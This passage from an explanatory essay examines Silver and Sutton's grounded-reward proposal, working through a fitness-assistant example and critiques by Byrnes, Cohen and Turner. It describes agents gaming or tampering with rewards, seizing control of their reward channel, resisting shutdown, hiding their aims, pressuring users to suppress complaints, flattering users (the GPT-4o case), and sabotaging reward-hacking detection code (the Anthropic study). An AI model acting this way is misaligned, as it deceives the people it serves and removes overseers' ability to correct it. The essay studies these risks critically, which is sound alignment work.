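The symbol θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers in the agent's policy, and φ (phi) stands for those in the reward function. In the fitness example, φ is the three weights. The record xₜ contains everything the agent has observed up to step t, including the user's messages. The reward function R_φ turns that record into the reward rₜ, and γ is the discount factor. E means the average over everything that depends on chance. The satisfaction reports u₁, u₂ and so on arrive far less often than the rewards. Asterisks mark the best values,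 so θ\*(φ) is the best policy for a given reward function.

The weights affect the user's satisfaction only through the policy, so new weights have no effect on it until the agent has learned from them and started to act differently. To improve the weights, the outer level has to estimate how changing them would alter the result of a whole course of learning. The simplest method is to change one weight at a time and see how the user's satisfaction changes. With three weights, this takes four trials, one with the current weights and one for each change. If each trial lasts a month, a single adjustment takes four months. With 100 weights, it would take more than eight years, though data from other users could shorten this considerably.

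### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have long run the outer level by hand. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how Sony's researchers trained an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. OpenAI's team chose the reward weights for its Dota 2 agent with help from expert players. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower.

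*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gave a more formal version. Evolution selects animals for reproductive success, but an animal learns from more immediate signals such as hunger, thirst and curiosity. The paper defined an optimal reward function as the one that leads a given learner to the highest average score across a range of environments, where the score stands in for reproductive success. The optimal reward problem is to find that function.

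In one of their experiments, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point for every step on which it was not hungry and nothing for drinking, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst even though thirst did not count towards the score. Every reward function that beat the best of those that left out thirst also penalised it. Performance peaked when the extra penalty for being thirsty as well as hungry was 0.04, and penalties that were too large kept the agent from eating often enough.

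The experiment supports the two-level idea, since a learner can do better when trained on a reward that differs from the outer goal. It also suggests a risk in the fitness example, where a small error in the weight given to sleep could have a large effect.

Trying every option is impossible for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. A faster method came from Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. They distinguish the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, from an intrinsic reward, which the system creates to help itself learn. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

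1. The agent plays with its current policy θ and records the extrinsic reward, such as the game score, along with the intrinsic reward from a network with parameters φ.
2. It changes θ to a new policy θ′ that makes actions more likely when a high total of both rewards followed them.
3. It changes φ in the direction that would have made θ′ earn more extrinsic reward.

The third step uses the chain rule from calculus:

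Effect of φ on the score = (effect of θ′ on the score) × (effect of φ on θ′)

Suppose that raising one number in φ by 1 would have raised one number in θ′ by 0.02, and that raising that number in θ′ by 1 adds 50 points. Raising the number in φ by 1 then adds about 50 × 0.02 = 1 point, so the algorithm raises it a little. The algorithm can calculate the 0.02 exactly because it carried out the policy update itself. It estimates the 50 from the game already played, correcting for the fact that the agent used θ rather than θ′ in that game. This means it doesn't need a separate trial for every weight.

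The method beat the same agent without intrinsic rewards on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because Zheng and colleagues reported results for their own method using the best of a range of settings on each game, but used standard settings for the ordinary agent. They did not tune for individual tasks in the tests on simulated robots, where they held back the extrinsic reward and delivered it every 20 steps. The method helped on four of the five tasks and did worse on the fifth.

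In a further test, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, and the extrinsic reward was used only to adjust the intrinsic one. This setup is the closest match to Silver and Sutton's scheme, in which the agent trains on the reward network's output and the user's satisfaction adjusts the network. It worked about as well as the mixture of both rewards on three of the five tasks, better on one and worse on another.

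Silver worked on two later or parallel versions. In one, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained a reward network over many complete lifetimes, each starting with an untrained agent. In one task, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The network learned to discourage the agent from its preferred object a few episodes before the swap, so the agent adapted sooner. The learned reward also worked for agents that used a different learning algorithm or had differently labelled controls. This would be useful in an assistant, because a user could replace the agent and keep the reward function that fits them. But when the agent stayed the same, a rival method that passed on a trained policy did better, because its agents did not have to learn from scratch.

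The other version is even closer to the fitness example. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, again including Silver, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game. Each agent saw points for events such as capturing a flag and learned how much each event should count as reward. The outer goal was to win. Thirty agents trained together, and the system replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones, including their reward weights. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players. An agent with weights set by hand levelled off below strong human players, and one rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The learned weights don't fully explain the best agents' results, because those agents also had a better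 memory design and more varied training partners.

This is strong evidence that a system can learn how to weigh several signals from a simple judgment of the outcome. But a match lasts five minutes and ends with a clear result, and the researchers ran thousands of matches in parallel. A fitness assistant can't test thirty sets of weights in parallel on the same user.

### Recent searches for reward functions

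Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the outer level more efficient in two main ways, one of which is to ask for fewer judgements. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses almost exactly the two levels above, with a reward network on the outside and a policy on the inside, and tests them on simulated walking and running. Each run allows 500 comparisons between pairs of short clips of movement, and the system chooses the pairs that several versions of the reward network rank most differently. A fitness assistant could similarly ask its user only about plans that its candidate weights rank differently. In the experiments, however, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher true return. A person would be less consistent and wouldn't have a true return to check.

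The other way is to have a language model write the reward function. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) starts with a request in words, such as asking a four-legged robot to trot. A language model writes a program that computes the reward, a new policy trains on it, and a video model describes what is wrong in videos of the result. Other language models then choose which earlier program to revise and how. On seven tasks, the video model rated how well the movement fitted the request at 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for earlier methods. Human judges preferred ROOT in 51–63% of comparisons, a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. Each candidate reward program also required training a policy from scratch for at least 20 million simulated steps.

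Two papers at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference took related approaches. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025) uses human feedback to guide a language model that evolves reward functions. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong et al., 2025) chooses among candidate rewards during training without human involvement.

Nested training can also improve language models. In Singh, Sredharan and colleagues' *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), one model solves problems and another writes comments on its attempts. The outer level trains the commenting model to help the solver earn more reward. On 500 mathematics problems, the solver scored 26.2% before training, 36.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 39.6% with comments from a fixed model and 46.6% when both models were trained. The outer signal was again one that a program could check, unlike a user's satisfaction.

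### Two readings of the scheme

Silver and Sutton describe the method so briefly that readers can disagree about what the agent would be trying to achieve. Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, interprets it as two separate learners in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), though he is unsure that this is what they mean. In his interpretation, a powerful main agent has a small learner inside its reward function, and the user has one button for good and one for bad. The small learner tries to earn presses of the good button by choosing weights on, say, 100 measurements, such as body mass index or a company's profits. The main agent trains only on the resulting weighted sum.

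"Era of Experience" suggests a different view in a footnote, in which grounded human feedback is the single reward that forms the agent's overall objective, and the agent pursues that objective by building an intrinsic reward from other signals and optimising it. The footnote cites a 2004 paper on intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning by Chentanez, Barto and Singh. Barto and Singh also co-wrote the 2009 paper on the origin of rewards.

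The two versions reward the agent differently in the fitness example if it can send a cheerful message that raises the user's satisfaction but has no effect on heart rate, sleep or steps. In Byrnes's version, the main agent gets no reward for the message as long as the weights stay fixed, but in the footnote's version the message counts as success, because satisfaction is the objective and the readings are only a means to it. Byrnes doubts that the two versions are equivalent, and this example supports his doubt. He objects to both because, he argues, a capable agent could exploit any of these rewards.

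Byrnes's version fits the main text better, because Silver and Sutton say that user feedback fine-tunes the reward function, and the agent trains on that function's output. But his reward function is simpler than theirs. A network that reads the user's stated goal and messages could change its weights as soon as the user mentioned a knee injury, whereas his small learner would have to wait for the user to press the buttons. The footnote better explains the purpose of the arrangement.

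### What the sketch leaves open

Any set of weights fixes an exchange rate between signals. The original fitness weights make an hour of sleep worth 400 steps, and the revised ones make it worth 6,000. The user never agreed to either rate. A weighted sum also lets a gain in one signal offset any loss in another. Under the revised weights, a night with only three hours of sleep lowers the reward by 2.4, and 24,000 extra steps make up for it. A neural network could instead represent a minimum amount of sleep, but Silver and Sutton do not say how it would learn that minimum.

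Slow feedback makes this worse, because each change of weights also leaves the agent's predictions out of date. Suppose the agent updates its predictions once a day by temporal difference learning, correcting a tenth of the error each time, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If the demanding plan earns 2.6 every day, its predicted return is 26, while a plan that earns 1.4 has a predicted return of 14. After the complaint, the demanding plan's true return is only 2, but its predicted return falls gradually. If the agent always suggests the plan with the higher prediction, it will keep suggesting the demanding one for 69 days.

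Engineers could avoid most of this delay by using the new weights to rescore stored readings. Bahrpeyma (2026), who reviews twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says it is still unknown how quickly a reward can change without making learning unstable. The best-known theoretical guarantee covers extra rewards that follow a fixed formula and leave the best policy unchanged. It cannot cover the fitness example, because the new weights are meant to change which plan is best.

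Silver and Sutton also write as if each agent had one user with settled wishes. Mathewson points out that people often disagree with each other, and sometimes with what they themselves wanted the day before. If a couple share a fitness assistant and one scores a week 9 while the other scores it 3, a system that maximises their average score treats that week as equal to one they both scored 6.

The sketch also leaves open who sets the outer goal. "Era of Experience" puts user feedback at the top, but one of its examples is an agent that works to reduce global warming, which affects far more people than its user. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver described a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being. Well-being differs from satisfaction, since a good training plan may leave someone dissatisfied for weeks. An insurer that pays for a fitness assistant might also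 have its own goal, such as fewer medical claims, while the user wants to feel less tired. The company that builds the assistant would decide whose score trains the reward function.

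## When the measured signal and the goal come apart

A step count comes from the real world, but it records a sensor's movements, while the user of a fitness assistant wants better health. Higher step counts usually go with better health because people mostly raise them by walking. An agent that learns to raise the count will keep relying on walking only if it finds no better way to raise it. Grounding ensures that the reward responds to a real event, but that event may not be what the user wanted.

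Robotics offers a simple example of this problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, imagine a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a particular place. Its sensors can show that the gripper has closed, but the gripper may have missed the cup. Even if every movement succeeds, the cup may still be dirty, and checking that requires a separate measurement. A reward for closing the gripper would be grounded by Silver and Sutton's definition, but a robot could earn it repeatedly without ever picking up the cup.

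Another weakness of steps and exam marks is that people usually want them for the sake of something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Whoever puts steps into a fitness reward believes that walking makes people fitter. That belief is mostly true, but it is formed before anyone has seen the results for this user. A grounded reward therefore still contains some human prejudgement, in the choice of what to measure.

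Specialists often choose reward signals badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for training self-driving cars, all from leading venues, and found flaws in nearly all of them. Driving is a single task that millions of people understand, whereas Silver and Sutton's reward network would have to select signals for any goal a user typed in.

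### Gaming and tampering

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring highly on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Byrnes cites the well-known case of a boat in the video game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to follow the race course, but it scored more points, which the game counted correctly, by spinning in circles while on fire.

Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with the process that measures or delivers it. The boat would have been tampering if it had rewritten its score. Tampering also defeats the purpose of the reward, so it can count as a special case of gaming, and Byrnes uses one term for both. The distinction matters when choosing a fix. Awarding points for passing markers along the course might stop the boat from circling, but no choice of points would help if the boat could set the score itself.

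Byrnes goes through Silver and Sutton's own examples and asks what a very capable agent could do to raise each reward:

| Goal or signal | What the agent might do | Is the measurement still accurate? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Force the user to exercise endlessly, on pain of death | Yes | Gaming |
| Fitness | Attach the step tracker to a paint shaker | No | Tampering |
| Fitness | Drug the user to lengthen their sleep | Yes, if any unconsciousness counts as sleep | Gaming |
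| Spanish exam results | Bribe or threaten the examiner | No | Tampering |
| User feedback | Force the user to give good feedback | No | Tampering |

The Spanish tutor could also do harm without cheating on the exam. Byrnes suggests that it might copy itself and earn or steal money around the world, in case the money could later help to hire tutors or fund research on language teaching. The user might really learn Spanish, but the exam result would not measure the harm to other people.

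Byrnes asks what each reward would favour if an agent had the means, because Silver and Sutton propose agents with superhuman abilities. A fitness assistant in 2026 is unlikely to threaten anyone. A weaker agent would find milder ways to raise its reward, such as teaching a pupil to pass a language exam without being able to hold a conversation.

### The paint shaker in numbers

The fitness formula from the previous section is a weighted sum of terms for heart rate, sleep and steps, where k is the number of thousands of steps above 6,000. Suppose a paint shaker makes the user's clip-on step counter register 120 steps a minute for ten hours. That is 72,000 steps, so k is 66. The user stays on the sofa, with heart rate and sleep unchanged, so only the steps add to the reward.

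Original weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.5): 0.5 × 66 = 33

Revised weights (0.3, 0.6, 0.1): 0.1 × 66 = 6.6

The best honest plan earned 2.6 under the original weights and 0.8 under the revised ones. The revision moved the agent from the demanding plan to the lighter one, but the shaker still scores far above both. With the other two weights fixed, the weight on steps would have to fall below about 0.009 before the lighter plan scored highest. At that weight, 2,000 extra steps of real walking add less than 0.02 to the reward, so this fix effectively discards the step count as a signal.

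Capping the step count works better. If the formula ignores steps above 12,000, k cannot exceed 6, and the shaker alone earns 0.6 under the revised weights, less than the lighter plan's 0.8. But the agent can earn 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2 by combining the lighter plan with the shaker. The user then gets a sensible plan and the false count does less damage, though the agent still earns more with the false count than without it.

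This supports Byrnes's main reply to the two-level scheme, in which the user's feedback adjusts the weights. He compares a reward with 100 adjustable weights to a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting of the weights rewards some dangerous behaviour, choosing between them cleverly doesn't help. The fitness example covers only one formula, and Byrnes argues from examples without proving that every possible reward has this fault. He invites Silver and Sutton to write code for a reward that avoids it.

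In the podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system should respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, and change course if its pursuit of a narrower target begins to upset them. Byrnes answers that such an agent could raise its reward by forcing people to give happier signals, or by altering them so that they do. A direct report from the user is the best protection against a faulty step counter, but it is also a measurement that an agent can interfere with.

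### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a good choice of signal cannot remove an agent's incentive to tamper with it. They consider an agent that has to learn from observations what its goal is. Earlier work had simply given an agent the power to change its inputs, as Ring and Orseau did with the "delusion box" in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out to explain why an agent would want to use that power.

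Their thought experiment begins with a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. By assumption the box is always right, so nobody has chosen the wrong thing to measure. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two theories then explain every reward the agent has ever received:

- The reward equals the number on the box (the "distal" model).
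- The reward equals the number the camera sees (the "proximal" model).

More experience of the ordinary kind cannot separate them. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories change according to how well each predicted the data:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the data if the camera theory is true ÷ probability of the data if the box theory is true)

As long as nothing blocks the camera, both theories predict the same rewards. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even a million observations leave the odds unchanged. To learn which theory is right, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes a simple test in which the agent puts a piece of paper with another number between the box and the camera. The reward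 then matches the paper. This refutes the box theory, and from then on the agent aims to control what the camera sees.

Whether the test is worth making depends on the agent's prior beliefs and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the agent averages a reward of 0.6, gives the camera theory a probability of 1 in 100, and could hold the reward at 1 if the theory were true. Suppose also that the test costs at most one step's reward. Without discounting, and leaving out the cost of taking control, the expected gain is:

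Over a million steps: 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000

Over a hundred steps: 0.01 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.4

The test is clearly worthwhile for the first agent but may not be for the second. Silver and Sutton want agents whose streams of experience last for years, so those agents would be closer to the first.

Once the agent has control of the camera, it has a reason to keep it. People would object and might switch the agent off, and an asteroid might hit the camera. More energy and more defences could always reduce such risks a little further, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for every available joule. Their conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen explains in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

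1. The agent forms theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box theory.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what it could gain from them.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough to make taking control of the reward possible.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that can be won.

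Cohen names cases where these assumptions fail. For a chess program, the theory that winning brings reward is far simpler than the theory that it is on Earth, running on a computer that people could interfere with. The program's bias towards the simpler theory is strong enough to break the third assumption. An agent that tries to maximize only its next few rewards breaks the fourth. Cohen has also designed an agent that breaks the second, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

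Showing the agent some examples with the camera covered, marked as false rewards, would not rule out every version of the camera theory. In the interview, Cohen considers a version of this remedy in which the operators press a button whenever a reward shouldn't count. The agent can then adopt the theory that reward equals whatever the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. This theory is only a little more complicated than the original camera theory and fits all the data. Cohen thinks that many such complications might eventually bias an agent towards the box theory, and would like someone to investigate.

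In the fitness example, the user's health corresponds to the number on the box, and the wearable device corresponds to the camera. The argument applies to any reward that reaches the agent through a physical channel, including every signal on Silver and Sutton's list and the ratings in RLHF. Grounding does not create the problem, but the proposal's long-running agents, wide range of actions and world models that predict reward all make Cohen's assumptions easier to satisfy.

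The argument is hard to test in advance. Cohen thinks an agent unable to take complete control would be foolish to do anything that looked bad, because people would shut it down. A capable agent of this kind might therefore behave well until it could take complete control, so good behaviour before then would be weak evidence against the argument.

### Whether an agent wants reward

Cohen's argument assumes that the trained agent chooses its actions to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner denies that training generally produces such an agent. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without getting reward.

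Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the computations that led to the action more likely to run again. Those computations presumably involved information about the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens habits of finding rubbish and putting it away. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. But it has never acted for the sake of the button, so in Turner's view it has no particular reason to seize it. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

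One objection is that agents selected for high reward in training should end up pursuing reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that goes with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in a maze, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. When an agent learns to pursue a stand-in for reward, such as red objects, and keeps pursuing it where it no longer matches the reward, this is called goal misgeneralisation, which can be dangerous in its own right.

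In the interview, Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well in a new game, the agent must work out what brings success, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Such an agent has a reason to interfere with the observation, whether or not anyone says that it "wants reward". Cohen regards evolution as a slow and crude optimiser. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a modern training program can use a model of the world to test an agent in imagined situations.

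Turner and Cohen disagree less than they first appear to. Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system may care only about its task, and describes this as an enormous bias towards the box theory. They disagree about whether a general agent will have that bias. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without learning a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum post, records an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

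Turner's argument would largely not cover Silver and Sutton's agents, because they would plan with a world model that predicts reward, which is something close to a representation of their own reward. Turner also says that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already read about rewards and about AI systems that cheat to get them, so it starts out less ignorant of the button than the tidying robot.

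Turner's essay shows that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that an agent will want reward. The essay is much less reassuring about specification gaming, which can happen even if the agent doesn't want reward. For example, if flattery scores higher than honesty during training, training will strengthen flattery.

### Training on approval, sales and votes

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which resemble the "likes" on Silver and Sutton's list of grounded rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, recognised a problem by the 27th, and began restoring the earlier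 version on the 28th.

According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' reactions.

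The case is good evidence that the weight given to user ratings can matter, but OpenAI published no measurements, and the update also changed the model's memory features and training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The ratings were also only partly grounded. A thumbs-up is a grounded reward for pleasing the user, who has read the answer, but it usually comes before the user has acted on the advice, which is too early to show whether the advice was good. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that they want feedback from people who have lived with the results, though such feedback would be slower and scarcer than button clicks.

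In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured the effect of training for approval more directly. They gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom compared two messages and chose one.

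In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. In the other, "text feedback", it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

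| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
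| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm usually rose along with success, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is, because for elections it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. Some of its percentages also sound dramatic because the starting rates were low. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

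El and Zou trained their models on the kinds of signals Silver and Sutton list, but the signals came from simulated people. Human participants gave the simulation some support, choosing the trained Llama's product description over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), but nobody bought or used anything. A reward that subtracted returns and complaints would presumably penalize some of the false claims, because customers would discover them, but voters and readers rarely find out so clearly that a claim was false.

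### Cheating on tests of code

Models also learn to cheat on code tests, although these are among the better grounded signals. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme where such cheating was possible. The model learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem.

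The cheating also affected the model's behaviour on other tasks, where it cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, though nobody had rewarded sabotage. The experiment shows that a flaw in a grounded reward can change an agent's behaviour well beyond the task where the flaw lies. But the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the result isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary training.

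## Whether a wrong reward can be corrected in time

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent's reward may be wrong at first, but they expect people to notice and correct it while the agent is running. Their example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that uses up the whole Earth to make paperclips. In their version, people show concern long before that happens, and the reward changes in response. This works only if signs of trouble appear early enough and the agent doesn't interfere with the correction.

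### The safety case

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, which "requires a high bar of trust and responsibility". An agent that no longer reasons in human terms may also be harder to interpret. But they also expect safety benefits, including the agent's ability to adapt. Unlike a fixed system, a learning agent can adjust when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live. It could also recognise that its behaviour was causing concern or distress, and change what it does.

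The reward function could also adapt, through the two-level scheme. Silver and Sutton think trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward gradually. People similarly set each other goals, then revise them when somebody games the system or neglects long-term well-being. Silver and Sutton add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Finally, Silver and Sutton suggest that the time needed for real-world testing may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself. For example, even a drug that AI helped to design has to go through trials.

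Silver made a similar case on DeepMind's podcast in April 2025. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise her resting heart rate could succeed by bringing it to zero. Silver replied that the user would say they were starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would switch to a different combination of measurements. He did not claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. The method works only if the user has time to complain. Fry would have time if the agent lowered her heart rate slightly each week, but not if it gave her a single overdose.

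### The natural brake

The argument about speed holds for drugs, alloys and the climate, where nobody can hurry the result, but it is much weaker for AI research, because most experiments on learning algorithms run entirely on computers. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has hired Junhyuk Oh, who was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes this as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research. Ineffable also plans to train its agent in a constructed world, which can run much faster than the real one.

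Slow results delay corrections too. A million users of a fitness assistant would supply more than 2,700 years of heart-rate readings in a single day, but nobody can observe the effects of a ten-year habit in less than ten years. The agent would therefore become very good at improving short-term signals long before anyone could check them against long-term results.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes published his reply to the paper on 24 April 2025. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, and disagrees that they know how to direct it. His argument has four main premises:

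1. Every reward that the user's feedback could select would favour dangerous behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent.
2. The agent chooses plans with its learned value function, which can depart from the reward in new situations.
3. An agent that plans well will treat people's attempts to correct it as an obstacle, and plan around them.
4. Without something like human social drives, an agent will be kind only when kindness serves its other aims.

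Byrnes concludes that such an agent would cooperate with people while it benefited from doing so and betray them as soon as it didn't. The argument depends most on the claim about correction, because if people could always correct the agent, the other premises would describe faults that engineers could repair.

### Patching the reward

Byrnes expects each fix to a reward to replace one problem with another. For example, a rule against causing distress signals gives a paperclip maker a reason to suppress the signals.

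His later post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) has a neater example. A penalty for lying sounds like a good idea and a penalty for getting caught lying sounds like a bad one, but in practice they are the same penalty, because the reward can only respond to lies that somebody detects. Suppose every lie gains the agent 1 point, a detected lie also costs it 10, and people detect a lie with probability q:

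Expected gain from lying = 1 − 10q

Lying increases the agent's expected reward whenever people detect fewer than one lie in ten. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to one in a hundred, but the lies that still increase expected reward are the ones people are least likely to detect.

This is a serious difficulty for any reward that depends on what people can observe. But better detection also narrows the range of lies that earn a reward, so the difficulty doesn't show that every such reward leads to disaster. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, so his premise is only about the kind of reward Silver and Sutton propose.

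### New situations

A planning agent can't observe the reward for something it hasn't done yet, so it compares plans by the returns its value function predicts. Training moves these predictions towards the rewards the agent receives, but only for situations it has experienced. In unfamiliar situations, the value function may rank a plan above others that would earn more reward, which is how goal misgeneralisation arises in such an agent.

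Byrnes's clearest example is people, whose brains he regards as reinforcement learning systems with rewards for things like eating when hungry. A highly addictive drug would bring a large reward, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Their value function assigns the plan a low value, so they never receive the reward that would raise it. An alcoholic may even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes describes this as editing one's own reward function to match one's values. This is sensible for the person, but an engineer who relied on the reward to control an agent would have reason for alarm if the agent did the same.

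Byrnes narrows the premise in the comments under the post, saying that an agent that keeps learning usually corrects this kind of error by acting on it. Suppose a fitness assistant has learned that walks improve heart rate, and it suggests one on a day of heavy wildfire smoke. The user's next heart-rate readings are worse, so the assistant lowers its prediction for walks on smoky days. Byrnes's exceptions are irreversible actions, such as an agent copying itself to other computers, and situations the agent deliberately avoids, as people avoid the drug. Silver and Sutton's continual learning is therefore an advantage over a system that stops learning on release, but it does not help with errors in these two cases, which matter most.

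### Correction as an obstacle

In what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop", engineers train an agent and watch what it does. If it does something they didn't intend, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this works well today and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate being turned off and prepare for it, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might hide its aims while gathering resources and copying itself elsewhere.

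The earlier fitness example shows where the incentive comes from. The demanding plan earned 2.6 a day until the user complained of exhaustion. After the weights changed, the best honest plan earned 0.8. A constant daily reward r has a return of r ÷ (1 − γ), so with γ at 0.9 the agent's prospects are:

If the user never complains: 2.6 ÷ 0.1 = 26

If the user complains and the weights change: 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8

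The agent can gain up to 18 points by talking the user out of complaining. It would still lose from the change if it judged the future by its original weights, because the lighter plan scores 1.4 a day on those weights, for a return of 14. The agent only needs to predict the complaint to have this incentive, and it need not be hostile. Silver and Sutton want agents to be able to make such predictions. The health assistant in their example has a world model that predicts the user's future dialogue as well as heart rate and sleep.

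The best answer available to Silver and Sutton is the version of the scheme in their footnote, which makes the user's satisfaction itself the objective. Such an agent gains by responding to exhaustion early, so it has no reason to resist a change of weights. But it has a reason to corrupt the evidence that correction depends on, for instance by pressuring the user.

A short planning horizon would weaken both incentives. Byrnes considers a reward for fitness over the next hour, an idea related to DeepMind's MONA method, but objects that this gives up long-term planning, one of the proposal's main attractions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and question the pursuit of general-purpose agents itself. They suggest a safer path, "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it.

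### Kindness without social drives

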